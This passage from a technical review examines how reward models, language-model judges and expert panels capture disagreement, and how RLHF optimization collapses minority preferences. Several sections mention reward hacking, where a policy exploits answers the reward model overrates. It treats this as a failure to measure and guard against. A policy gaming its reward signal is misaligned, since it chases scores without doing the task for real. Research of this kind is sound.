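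The AUROC also has a ceiling below 1. Suppose experts would split 60 to 40 on half of the pairs and 95 to 5 on the other half, and four experts judge each pair. If researchers call a pair contested whenever the four are not unanimous, they will label 16% of the 60–40 pairs as agreed and 19% of the 95–5 pairs as contested. A model that perfectly separated the two groups would have an AUROC of about 0.83 against those labels.

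### Scalar models on contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. Paid annotators labeled both datasets, and some of MultiPref's had relevant expertise. The researchers trained each scalar model twice, once on majority labels and once with every annotator's vote as a separate example.

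A scalar model that had learned the vote shares would give its favored answer a probability near 0.5 on contested pairs and a high probability on agreed pairs. On MultiPref, the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels gave its favored answer an average probability of 0.79 when no annotator had rejected the majority's choice, and 0.66 when most annotators had recorded a tie. Training on every vote lowered these averages to 0.67 and 0.58. But both versions gave contested and agreed pairs similar margins.

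This result counts against the idea that training on individual votes teaches a model the vote share. The votes average to the correct share, and training on them made the model less confident. However, it also became less confident about pairs on which annotators agreed, so its confidence still did not show which pairs were contested.

### Spotting contested pairs

The researchers then measured how well each model could find the pairs in which annotators significantly preferred opposite answers. For scalar models, they treated a small margin as the sign of a contested pair. For mean-and-variance models, they used the low values of

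$$|\mu_A - \mu_B| - \lambda(\sigma_A + \sigma_B)$$

which become lower as the means get closer or the standard deviations get larger. They chose λ on 500 development examples. The five-way classifier used the product of the probabilities of a 1 and a 5. The table also includes two large public scalar models, Skywork with 27 billion parameters and Nvidia's Nemotron with 70 billion, which the researchers tested only on MultiPref because both had trained on versions of HelpSteer2.

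| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, scalar | 0.651 | 0.494 | – | – |
| Nemotron, scalar | 0.638 | 0.400 | – | – |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Scalar regression on ratings, majority labels | – | – | 0.669 | 0.488 |
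| Scalar regression on ratings, all votes | – | – | 0.675 | 0.481 |
| Mean and variance, original DPL loss | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, label shares | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Five-way classifier | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

Every scalar model scored below 0.5, and every distributional model above it. The mean-and-variance model trained on label shares could detect disagreement and was as accurate as the best scalar model. The original DPL loss, which ignores ties and the strength of preferences, did much worse, with an accuracy on MultiPref barely above chance.

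A model with an AUROC below 0.5 can still provide useful information about disagreement. Nemotron's 0.400 means that its margins were usually larger on contested pairs than on others. Treating a large margin as the sign of a contested pair would have raised its AUROC to 0.600, close to the 0.615 of the best distributional model on MultiPref. Contested pairs may get large margins because their answers often differ in length, format or willingness to comply, and reward models respond strongly to such features. A developer would need some pairs with several votes to learn whether large or small margins indicate disagreement, but the researchers already used such pairs to choose λ.

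The differences among the distributional models are also uncertain. About 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs are strongly contested, or roughly 75 of the 500 test pairs, so the standard error of an AUROC is about 0.04. The best distributional models beat the scalar models trained on the same data by more than chance would explain, but chance could explain the five-way classifier's lead of 0.066 over the label-share model.

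Even an AUROC of 0.648 is modest. Suppose 150 of 1,000 pairs are contested, and the scores of contested and uncontested pairs follow bell curves of equal width. A developer who flags the 200 highest-scoring pairs would catch about 52 of the contested ones, compared with 30 by flagging at random. The developer would also wrongly flag about 148 uncontested pairs and miss about 98 contested ones. Some of these errors come from the small panels, but the researchers did not estimate a noise ceiling, so the table can't show how many.

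Zhang and colleagues also tried the five-way classifier on WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model scores answers to real users' requests. They averaged the classifier's scores over five leading models' answers to each prompt and read the 50 prompts rated most divisive. In 21 of them, some answers complied with the request and others refused. In another eight, the request had several reasonable readings. The classifier can therefore find plausibly divisive prompts. Zhang and colleagues don't give the same counts for the rest of WildBench, so it's unclear how much better the classifier is than choosing prompts at random.

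### Distances to human ratings

Wang and colleagues compared the distribution of scores sampled from their diffusion model with the ratings that HelpSteer2's paid annotators gave to the same answer. They used three baselines. The global prior predicts the dataset's overall distribution of ratings for every answer, the global Gaussian predicts one bell curve for every answer, and the point baseline predicts a single score. A lower distance means a closer match to the annotators' ratings.

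| Prediction | Helpfulness, Wasserstein | Helpfulness, Manhattan | Correctness, Wasserstein | Correctness, Manhattan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 0.804 | 0.907 | 0.846 | 1.006 |
| Global prior | 1.030 | 1.012 | 1.019 | 0.994 |
| Global Gaussian | 1.032 | 1.054 | 1.024 | 1.052 |
| Point baseline | 1.032 | 1.407 | 0.995 | 1.386 |

On helpfulness, the diffusion model had the lowest distance on both measures. On correctness, its Manhattan distance was slightly worse than the global prior's, which makes the same prediction for every answer. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, a third measure, was also better for the diffusion model than for the global prior on helpfulness (0.215 versus 0.231) and worse on correctness (0.251 versus 0.224).

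A prediction can do well on Wasserstein distance by being in roughly the right part of the scale, so the diffusion model's advantage on correctness may come from predicting which answers were good rather than how people disagreed about them. That would also explain why it lost its lead on the two measures that ignore how far apart the scores are.

These distances are hard to judge because the comparison has no noise ceiling. Each HelpSteer2 answer has only three to five ratings. Suppose the true distribution for an answer puts 40% on the middle score, 20% on each neighboring score and 10% on each extreme. Even a perfect model's average Manhattan distance from the observed distribution would be 0.93 with three ratings and 0.66 with five. HelpSteer2's annotators agreed more often than this example implies, so the real limit is probably lower. But part of the diffusion model's 0.907 must be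 sampling noise that no model could remove.

The researchers also tested whether the model's samples formed several peaks, meaning they fell into separate parts of the rating scale, on answers that divided people. For helpfulness, the samples formed several peaks on 37.6% of answers whose human ratings were within one point of each other, 55.5% of answers whose ratings differed by at least two points, and 63.2% of answers with both low and high ratings. The results for correctness were almost the same.

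The trend is in the right direction, but the model also produced several peaks for more than a third of the answers on which people nearly agreed. Using separate peaks to flag answers whose helpfulness ratings differed by two points or more would give an AUROC of 0.59. Using them to distinguish answers with both low and high ratings from those with close ratings would give 0.63. These figures are similar to those of Zhang and colleagues, although the two studies defined disagreement differently.

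The samples also reflect the model's own uncertainty. Wang and colleagues used the diffusion model to pick the best of several answers to mathematics problems, and measured overlap as how often a sample for the runner-up beat a sample for the winner. Dropping the 30% of problems with the most overlap raised accuracy from 50.8% to 57.0%. Mathematics problems have right answers, so this overlap can't come from legitimate differences of opinion.

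### Language models that predict people's votes

Many developers now use a language model as a judge in place of human annotators. Zhang and colleagues tested one with a standard prompt to choose the better of two answers or declare a tie. On MultiPref, the judge chose a winner in 73.1% of the pairs on which annotators agreed and 73.8% of the contested pairs. When most annotators had recorded a tie, it chose a winner in 42.6% of pairs.

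On contested pairs where one answer complied with a request and the other refused, the judge preferred the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Training or selecting a model with such a judge would push the model toward one side of a question that split the annotators.

That prompt asked the judge for its own verdict, but a language model might do better if asked directly how people would vote. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) tested this on 3,113 items from ChaosNLI, where 100 general annotators had judged how two sentences relate. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, predicted what share of them chose each of the three labels. Its average Manhattan distance from the real shares was 0.458. Lail used the distance between two random halves of the annotators, 0.158, as the noise ceiling.

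The judge's error was therefore about three times the noise ceiling. Even this comparison favors the judge, because the ceiling includes sampling noise from both halves, while a perfect prediction would differ from one 50-annotator half by only about 0.11. A distance of 0.458 means that the judge put about 23% of the probability on the wrong labels, yet its stated confidence averaged 90 out of 100. The correlation between its confidence and its error on individual items was only −0.13.

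Lail also estimated that the judge's prediction was worth about five human labels. That fits the size of the error. If people split 60%, 30% and 10% over three labels, the shares among five randomly chosen people miss the true shares by about 0.46 on average, summed over the three labels. A single call to the judge can therefore replace a small panel but is a poor substitute for a large one. The test used one judge model and one prompt design.

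To test whether the judge's confidence reflects how much it is guessing, Lail gave it descriptions of 500 weighted three-sided dice and asked it to predict the results of 100 rolls. When the description contained no information about the weighting, the judge's average confidence was 91. When the description almost determined the answer, its predictions were nearly perfect but its confidence was 15. A developer who sends an expert the items on which a judge reports low confidence would be relying on a number with little connection to the judge's errors.

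How a model was trained may also affect how well it predicts disagreement. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared RLHF-trained language models to related models that had learned to reason through rewards for answers a program can verify. The models, which had between 8 billion and 671 billion parameters, predicted the votes of non-specialist annotators on hate speech, three kinds of emotion in online posts, and the helpfulness of chatbot answers in HelpSteer2.

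The researchers used random samples of 1,000 items and sets of 200 divided items, on which the minority held between a third and half of the votes. On the divided items, the models trained on verifiable answers were closer to the human vote shares in only 18% of comparisons. On the random samples, they were closer in 62% of comparisons, but were better at identifying items with high vote variance in only 40%.

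Reasoning itself did not seem to be the cause. The RLHF models did better on the divided items in 70% of comparisons when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which a pair of related models disagreed. In 85% of them, the model trained on verifiable answers focused on the annotation guideline and assumed that people would apply it the same way, while the RLHF model considered people with different backgrounds. This explanation is reasonable, but it rests on a small sample that the researchers read themselves.

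How a model was asked mattered more than its training. In 98% of comparisons on the divided items, asking a model for the percentage of people who would choose a label matched the human shares better than asking it ten times for the most likely label and counting the answers.

No method predicted disagreement well on HelpSteer2. The best correlation between predicted and actual vote variance was 0.230, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Two small models trained on human vote shares had correlations of 0.003 and 0.020 on this dataset, although one of them reached 0.554 on hate speech.

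A simple baseline also beats the language models on HelpSteer2's divided items. The minority share on these items is always between a third and a half, so a program that always predicted an even split would miss the majority's share by at most 0.167. The best language model missed by 0.180 on average. The same program would do badly on a random sample, where people often agree, so an evaluation needs both kinds of test.

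### Physicians judging medical answers

Most of these tests used paid annotators, and the closest to a professional panel was the two domain experts who judged each MultiPref pair. Zhang and colleagues counted the experts' votes the same way as the other annotators' votes, so their AUROC does not show how well a reward model recovers disagreement among experts. Studies of physicians use more specialists, but they test classifiers and language model judges rather than reward models.

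Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. In each judgment, a physician decided whether a model's answer in a medical conversation met a written criterion. At least two physicians judged each of the 29,511 cases, and they disagreed on 22.5% of them.

The researchers then trained simple classifiers to predict which cases would split the physicians. A classifier that used features such as answer length and the wording of the criterion had an AUROC of 0.58. Classifiers that used a numerical summary of the whole text from a general-purpose language model scored 0.485 at best, slightly worse than guessing.

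This result is weaker than those on paid annotators, but the best achievable result may also be lower, because 94% of the cases had exactly two judges. If every physician had a 13% chance of departing from a shared answer on each case, two physicians would disagree about 22.5% of the time, and no model could predict from the text which cases they would disagree on. The data cannot rule this out, since no physician judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-read atypical breast biopsies gave the same diagnosis as before only 53% of the time.

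However, the disagreement was not entirely random. Separate labels, agreed by physicians, recorded whether each conversation lacked helpful information. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases with missing context or ambiguous phrasing, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. They disagreed on 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain but nothing was missing.

If that result holds, much of the predictable disagreement comes from gaps in the question, and a developer could reduce it by having the model ask for the missing details. But the missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in the judgments, so a model with a separate output for each physician would gain little from learning who is strict and who is lenient. It could still gain from learning which physicians react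 differently to particular cases, though the researchers could not separate those reactions from random variation.

Expert disagreement may be easier to predict when experts grade images on a fixed scale. Borgohain and Mariathas report that an earlier study of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, predicted expert disagreement with an AUROC of 0.78. They also cite disagreement rates of 30% to 40% among radiologists, but those rates don't measure whether a model can reproduce the disagreement.

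### Dermatologists and image classifiers

The most detailed tests on panels come from dermatology, and all involve classifiers that name a skin condition from a photograph. Developers often build the correct answer for these classifiers from several opinions. *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019) used lists of up to three possible diagnoses from each of three dermatologists, and combined them with votes weighted by each diagnosis's position. The combined lists were more reproducible than those of individual dermatologists (0.73 against 0.62), but a new panel would still not have produced exactly the same answer.

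Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, argue that the usual method of scoring a classifier against one combined label makes it look better than it is. They use the dermatologists' lists to estimate many plausible sets of probabilities for the possible conditions, then average the classifier's accuracy across these sets and use the spread to show how uncertain the accuracy is. They found that the usual method severely overestimated performance on skin conditions, and that results could change by several percentage points. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) describes versions of the AUROC that accept vote shares instead of yes-or-no labels, which avoids the same loss of information.

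A classifier's errors tend to fall where dermatologists disagree. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye et al., 2024) grouped cases by how many of three dermatologists agreed. The table shows how often the correct condition was among the classifier's first three suggestions in two datasets, CLIN and PAT.

| Panel of three | CLIN, classifier | CLIN, dermatologists | PAT, classifier | PAT, dermatologists |
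|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agreed | 81.6% | 91.5% | 72.2% | 94.9% |
| Two agreed | 74.6% | 74.6% | 75.7% | 87.3% |
| None agreed | 63.0% | 61.6% | 61.6% | 72.9% |

In CLIN, the classifier and the dermatologists both became less accurate with each step of disagreement. In PAT, the classifier did no better on unanimous cases than on cases where two dermatologists agreed, so its difficulties matched those of the experts less well.

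*When AI and Experts Agree on Error* collected skin images that classifiers consistently got wrong. Agreement among dermatologists, measured by a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.275 on these images and 0.456 on a comparison set. These results show that experts and classifiers find some of the same images hard, but not that a classifier's probabilities match how expert opinion divides. A classifier can be wrong on a contested image while giving one diagnosis a probability of 99%.

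The size of the spread also depends on which experts a developer asks. *Human expertise or artificial intelligence?*, a study of nail disorders, found that agreement rose with experience. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, residents scored 0.57, board-certified dermatologists 0.74 and specialists in nail diseases 0.92 when researchers counted both the main diagnosis and the alternatives. A model that perfectly reproduced the residents' spread would therefore greatly exaggerate how much the nail specialists disagreed. The AI systems agreed with one another at 0.66, but their agreement with the dermatologists was below zero, so the first figure would have been a poor guide to the second.

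*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) uses a design that would also suit reward models. On 78 cases, it leaves out each of three dermatologists in turn and uses the other two as the reference. It scores the left-out dermatologist and the model against that reference in the same way, and lets the model name only as many diagnoses as the dermatologist did. The dermatologist's score is a realistic target for the model because it shows how well a colleague would do.

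A developer could leave out one of the ten specialists at a time and test whether the reward model predicts that person's choice better than the other nine specialists' vote share does. For a pair with a true share of 0.6, the expected squared error is 0.24 for a perfect prediction and 0.267 for the nine specialists' vote share, so a model with an error between the two would predict the tenth specialist better than the other nine do. Always predicting 0.5 would also have a lower error than the vote share on that pair, at 0.25. The test must therefore include pairs on which the specialists agree, where the vote share's error is close to zero and the constant prediction's error is still 0.25.

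## What policy optimization does with the spread

Even a reward model that predicted the tenth specialist's choice as well as possible would not guarantee a policy that reflects the specialists' disagreement. The policy learns only from the number that the training algorithm computes from the reward model's output, and that number depends on the KL coefficient, the reference policy and how the algorithm handles a distribution.

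### The objective and its solution

Standard RLHF looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes average reward minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The penalty is the KL divergence between the two policies multiplied by the KL coefficient $\beta$, so a small $\beta$ lets the policy chase reward more freely. For each prompt, the best policy has a simple form:

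$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}}$$

For two answers, the odds of writing A are therefore the reference policy's odds multiplied by $e^{m/\beta}$, where $m$ is A's reward margin. The table applies this to the specialists' six-to-four vote, using the margin that reproduces it, 0.405.

| Reference policy's share for A | β | Trained policy's share for A |
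|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 60% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 98% |
| 80% | 1 | 86% |
| 20% | 1 | 27% |

Every row uses the same reward model, but only the first reproduces the specialists' vote. At β = 0.1, the policy almost never writes the answer that four of the ten specialists prefer.

Optimizing a policy for expected reward ignores the spread in expert ratings, even when the reward model is distributional. If the reward of each answer $y$ is a random draw with mean $\mu(y)$, the expected reward of a policy $\pi$ is $\sum_y \pi(y)\mu(y)$. Expectation is linear, so the variance drops out. An answer that six experts rate 5 and four rate 1 enters the objective as 3.4, just as it would if all ten rated it 3.4.

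With mean ratings as rewards and β at 1, A leads B by 0.4 and the policy writes A 60% of the time. This matches the six-to-four vote only by coincidence. If the scale were longer and the six enthusiasts gave A a 10, A's mean would be 6.4 and the policy would write it 97% of the time, although the vote would be the same.

### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, examine how a policy can misrepresent people's preferences even when the reward model is perfect. In the simplest case, with no penalty, if 51% of people prefer one answer and the reward model records this accurately, the policy that maximizes reward always writes that answer, because any weight on a lower-scoring answer reduces the average reward. They call the extreme outcome, in which the policy virtually disregards the minority, preference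 collapse.

The KL penalty prevents this only by biasing the trained policy toward the reference policy. If the reference policy writes A 1% of the time and B 99%, a policy trained with β at 1 writes A about 1.5% of the time, even though most specialists prefer A. A skewed reference policy can therefore suppress a majority preference as easily as a minority one. Xiao and colleagues prove that replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence, the family of measures it belongs to, does not remove the bias, because the reference probabilities still multiply the result. Stopping training early reduces the bias but does not change the policy that training moves toward.

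To see how often reference policies are skewed, the researchers sampled pairs of responses from two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The models' relative probabilities for the two responses were usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward models' preferences were more evenly spread. The likely reason is that the responses differed in length. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so if each token has a probability of about one half, ten extra tokens make a text about a thousand times less likely.

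This test compares two exact texts. A short answer and a long one can recommend the same treatment, so a policy can be a thousand times more likely to produce the short one without favoring any school of thought. The test therefore shows that the reference policy distorts the odds between texts, but not how often a whole point of view disappears.

### A penalty that reproduces the vote

Xiao and colleagues then looked for a penalty that would make the policy match the reward model. Their target is $\pi(y) = e^{r(y)}/\sum_{y'} e^{r(y')}$, which gives A and B the same relative probability as the Bradley-Terry model gives to preferring each of them. They replace the KL penalty with an unknown function $R$ and find what it must be:

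1. Write the objective for one prompt as $\sum_i \pi_i\,(r_i + R(\pi_i))$, where the probabilities must sum to 1.
2. At the best policy, the derivative with respect to each $\pi_i$ must equal the same constant. This gives $r_i + R(\pi_i) + \pi_i R'(\pi_i) = \text{constant}$.
3. In the target policy, $r_i$ equals $\ln \pi_i$ plus a constant. Substituting this gives $R(\pi) + \pi R'(\pi) = -\ln \pi + \text{constant}$.
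4. The left side is the derivative of $\pi R(\pi)$. Integrating both sides and dividing by $\pi$ gives $R(\pi) = -\ln \pi + C_1 + C_2/\pi$.

The terms with $C_1$ and $C_2$ add the same amount to the objective for every policy, so only $-\ln \pi$ matters. Its average is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how varied its answers are. The matching penalty is therefore a bonus for variety with a weight of one, and the solution doesn't depend on the reference policy. For the specialists' pair, the policy writes A 60% of the time, however often the reference policy did.

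The reference policy also keeps the text readable. When the researchers trained OPT-1.3B with the entropy bonus alone, its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the model that wrote it, was about 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. Nearly all possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and a reward model that has never seen such strings may score some of them highly. The researchers therefore used a conditional version, which applies the entropy bonus to responses that are likely enough under the reference policy and the usual KL penalty to the rest.

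They tested it with reward models trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, whose raters were not specialists. They measured the KL divergence between the policy's relative probabilities for two responses and the reward model's preference between them. The table shows the best result for each setting across several thresholds of "likely enough".

| Model and β | Standard RLHF | Conditional matching |
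|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 |
| Llama-2-7B, β = 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 1 | 1.17 | 0.89 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 |

Matching lowered the divergence in every setting, but even the best value is high. For comparison, a policy that gave one response in every pair all the probability, while the reward model scored both equally, would score 0.69. A policy that gave both responses equal probability would score only 0.02 on a pair with a preference of 60%. In the Llama model with β at 1, matching also lengthened responses from 108 to 254 tokens on average and lowered the entropy of the output from 1.05 to 0.79, although the method rewards entropy. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the policy concentrated on responses above the threshold.

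The results at β = 0.1 also need care because the researchers divide the reward by β before matching it. At that setting, the target for the specialists' pair would be 98% instead of 60%, so a policy could match it perfectly and still suppress the minority.

Matching also reproduces the reward model's preferences rather than people's. If a reward model trained on majority labels gives A a margin of 3, the matched policy will write A 95% of the time. A developer who wants the specialists' 60% must first train the reward model on vote shares or individual votes.

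Matching the specialists' odds between individual texts can also distort the split between opinions when one opinion can be worded in more ways than another. Suppose the policy can express recommendation A in three equally good ways and B in only one, and the specialists prefer A six to four whichever wording of A they compare with B. The matched policy gives each wording of A 1.5 times the probability of B, so it recommends A 82% of the time, although only 60% of the specialists prefer A.

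### One number from a distribution

Matching still starts from one reward per answer. A developer with a distributional reward model can instead change how the distribution is reduced to a single number. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives two formulas for this number, which the paper calls the effective reward.

The cautious formula comes from an imaginary opponent. The reward model predicts a distribution $p$ for an answer's reward, and the opponent may replace it with any distribution $Q$ to make the answer look worse, but pays a cost of $\beta$ times the KL divergence from $p$. The effective reward is the lowest total the opponent can reach:

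$$\tilde r_{\text{cautious}} = \min_Q\left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\right\} = -\beta \ln \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

The opponent's best choice is to multiply the probability of each reward by $e^{-r/\beta}$ and rescale. For answer A at β = 1, this raises the weight of the four critics from 40% to 97% and lowers the average reward to 1.11. Adding the opponent's penalty of 0.78 gives an effective reward of 1.89. All ten specialists gave B a 3, so its effective reward stays at 3.0, and A's share falls from 60% to 25%.

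The optimistic formula comes from treating $e^{r/\beta}$ as the probability that an answer is the best possible one. Averaging this probability over the reward distribution and multiplying it by the reference policy gives

$$\tilde r_{\text{optimistic}} = \beta \ln \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]$$

which is 4.50 for answer A at β = 1. The cautious value is never above the mean, and the optimistic value is never below it. If the distribution is Gaussian, both formulas reduce to the mean minus or plus a multiple of the variance:

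$$\tilde r = \mu \mp \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

Hahami and colleagues use the cautious formula to unify three rules that developers had applied to ensembles of reward models. As β grows, the effective reward approaches the average of the ensemble's scores. As β approaches zero, it approaches the lowest score. The third rule subtracts a tunable multiple of the variance from the mean. The formula gives this rule when the scores are Gaussian, with the multiple set at $1/(2\beta)$.

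The table shows these limits for answer A.

| β | Cautious | Cautious, Gaussian formula | Optimistic | A's share over B, using the mean | A's share over B, using the cautious value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.20 | 3.21 | 3.59 | 51% | 51% |
| 1 | 1.89 | 1.48 | 4.50 | 60% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 1.09 | −15.8 | 4.95 | 98% | almost 0% |

The Gaussian formula works at β = 10 but gives −15.8 at β = 0.1, far below the lowest rating any specialist gave. Hahami and colleagues show the same failure in an illustration with ten reward models, two of which flag a suspect response. They still recommend the Gaussian formula as the default for small ensembles, because the finer shape of a distribution is hard to estimate from a few samples. With five members, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%. For the specialists, whose ratings form two peaks, the exact formula is safer.

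The variance penalty has a further problem when the distribution comes from comparisons. Votes do not determine the scale of a Gaussian reward model, but rescaling multiplies the mean by a factor and the variance by the square of that factor, so it can change which response the penalty favors. Suppose a model gives A a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1.96, and gives B a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0. At β = 1, A's cautious value is 1.58 and B's is 3. If the model had learned the same rewards at a tenth of the scale, A's value would be 0.33 and B's 0.30, so A would rank higher. Quantiles grow in proportion to the scale, so a rule based on them would at least keep the same order.

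### Whether disagreement deserves a penalty

Developers introduced cautious rewards to stop reward hacking, in which the policy finds answers that the reward model overrates. An unusually high score on an unfamiliar answer is often a mistake, so it makes sense to lower the scores of answers on which the ensemble's members disagree. Hahami and colleagues state that this penalty helps only if the variance tracks epistemic uncertainty, which is doubt that comes from limited knowledge. However, they present the formula as usable with any distributional reward model, including those whose distribution describes how people differ.

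The case for the penalty is weaker when the variance comes from disagreement among experts. The six 5s for answer A are not errors that a better reward model would correct. Consulting more specialists would not remove the penalty either, so the policy would keep avoiding A.

A cautious reward also gives dissenters more influence as β falls. Suppose nine specialists give an answer a 5 and one gives it a 1. Its cautious value is 3.15 at β = 1, slightly above B's, but 2.15 at β = 0.5. At β = 0.5, the policy would write this answer only 15% of the time when the alternative is B. The single 1 would have this effect even if it was a mistake.

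Caution is easier to defend when the low ratings reflect a risk of harm. If the four critics gave A a 1 because it could injure some patients, a developer might accept a bland answer to avoid that risk. Caution is harder to defend when the two groups weigh the same benefits differently, because the bland answer then matches neither group's view. The reward distribution looks the same in both cases, so the developer has to find out why the specialists object.

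The penalty also applies to each answer separately. In the earlier example, five specialists give answer F a 5 and answer G a 1, and the other five do the reverse. At β = 1, each answer has a cautious value of 1.68. An answer that all ten specialists rate 2 therefore gets a higher effective reward than either, even though a policy that alternated between F and G would give every specialist an average of 3. The optimistic formula instead favors answers that some people love, however much others dislike them, and it would do so just as readily when the high scores were the reward model's mistakes.

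### Experiments with cautious rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a more cautious way of scoring answers with the reward models they had trained on Anthropic's combined helpfulness and harmlessness judgments. They scored each answer by the 0.01 quantile of its predicted distribution, the value that 99% of the distribution lies above, instead of the mean. They then counted how often each model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, and how often it agreed with raters about which answer to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

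| Reward model and score | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, without the quantile | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, without the quantile | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Without the quantile, both distributional models scored harmful answers higher more often than the scalar model did. The improvement therefore came from the cautious quantile score, which did not reduce the categorical model's accuracy on helpfulness. The researchers did not train a policy with either score.

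The test is unusually favorable to cautious methods, because most developers would want the harmlessness raters to prevail on a jailbreak prompt. The quantile rule follows the lowest scores, whoever gave them. For answer A, every quantile up to the 0.4 level is 1, so the rule would let four critics veto the answer, and it would let one critic in fifty do the same.

Other researchers have applied caution during policy training. Hahami and colleagues cite Nicolai Dorka's quantile regression, which trains the policy on the lower quantiles of the predicted distribution. With ten quantiles, averaging the lowest five would give answer A a value of 1.8, close to the cautious value at β = 1.

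PRISM, the mixture of Gaussians, accounts for uncertainty earlier, while the reward model trains, by having its uncertain components learn less from each judgment. Zhou and colleagues report that policies trained with PRISM resisted reward hacking better than those trained with scalar rewards, which often peaked early and then collapsed. That result concerns the quality of the reward signal, however. If the policy receives only the weighted average of the components' means, the differences between components affect it no more than the specialists' variance affects a policy trained on the 3.4.

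Fang and colleagues compared several reward models by using them to guide a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy. They trained the reward models on the pooled votes of MultiPref's ordinary and expert annotators. In the best-of-N test, the policy generated several answers to each of 500 prompts and the reward model picked one. In the other test, they trained the policy on 20,000 examples with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. A larger public reward model, UltraRM-13b, then scored the results.

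The models with two thresholds per answer did best in both tests, and the version with threshold labels from Skywork led in best-of-N. Fang and colleagues also scored answers by the quantile $\mu + \Phi^{-1}(q)\,\sigma$ and found that lower quantiles led to better selections. The soft-label scalar, majority-label scalar and plain Gaussian models performed about equally in best-of-N, but the majority-label and Gaussian models quickly degraded under PPO, which the researchers attribute to reward hacking.

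The two tests may differ because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, while PPO also uses the margins, which majority labels make larger. Under the objective, doubling every margin has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β. Soft labels may therefore protect a policy partly by acting like a stronger KL penalty, so a fair comparison would tune β separately for each reward model.

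Best-of-N sampling does not preserve disagreement any better. If the policy produces A and B equally often and the reward model ranks A higher, choosing the best of four samples yields A 94% of the time, whether experts preferred A six to four or unanimously.

Fang and colleagues' results cannot show whether the policy preserved disagreement. UltraRM-13b gives each answer one score, so a policy would do best by always writing the answer with the highest score. The gain from using lower quantiles does not show this either, because much of the learned standard deviation probably reflects the automatic scorers and not the annotators. Penalizing answers with a large standard deviation can reduce the reward model's errors without representing anyone's dissent. Researchers could test whether the policy represents disagreement by sampling many of its answers after training, sorting them by the view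 they express, and comparing each view's share with the votes of a new panel.

### Ignoring answers the judges dispute

Developers can also withhold the reward when judges disagree. Liu, Harrington and colleagues did this in *Judging the Judges* (2026), where language models judged the answers of a 4-billion-parameter model being trained on medical and scientific questions. Each judge scored an answer from 1 to 5 against written criteria, and the scores became the reward. The learning algorithm, GRPO, compares eight answers to the same prompt and makes the better ones more likely.

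The researchers measured disagreement as the gap between two judges' ratings divided by the largest possible gap, which is 4. When disagreement exceeded a threshold, usually 0.3, they replaced the answer's reward with the average reward of the undisputed answers in its group. The answer then counted as neither better nor worse than the others, so it had no effect on the update. If one judge rated answer A 5 and another rated it 1, the disagreement would be 1 and A would not affect the update. Averaging the ratings would instead give A a 3, the same as B.

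The medical tests used HealthBench, a set of health conversations with written criteria, and the science tests used GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult questions with known answers. In medicine, averaging the ratings of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a score of 0.307, below the 0.339 of the best single judge. Ignoring the roughly 5% of answers with the most disagreement between the two judges raised the score to 0.347. The best version of the method, which also gave more weight to confident judges, scored 0.364. Confidence weights alone, used with a different pair of judges, scored 0.330.

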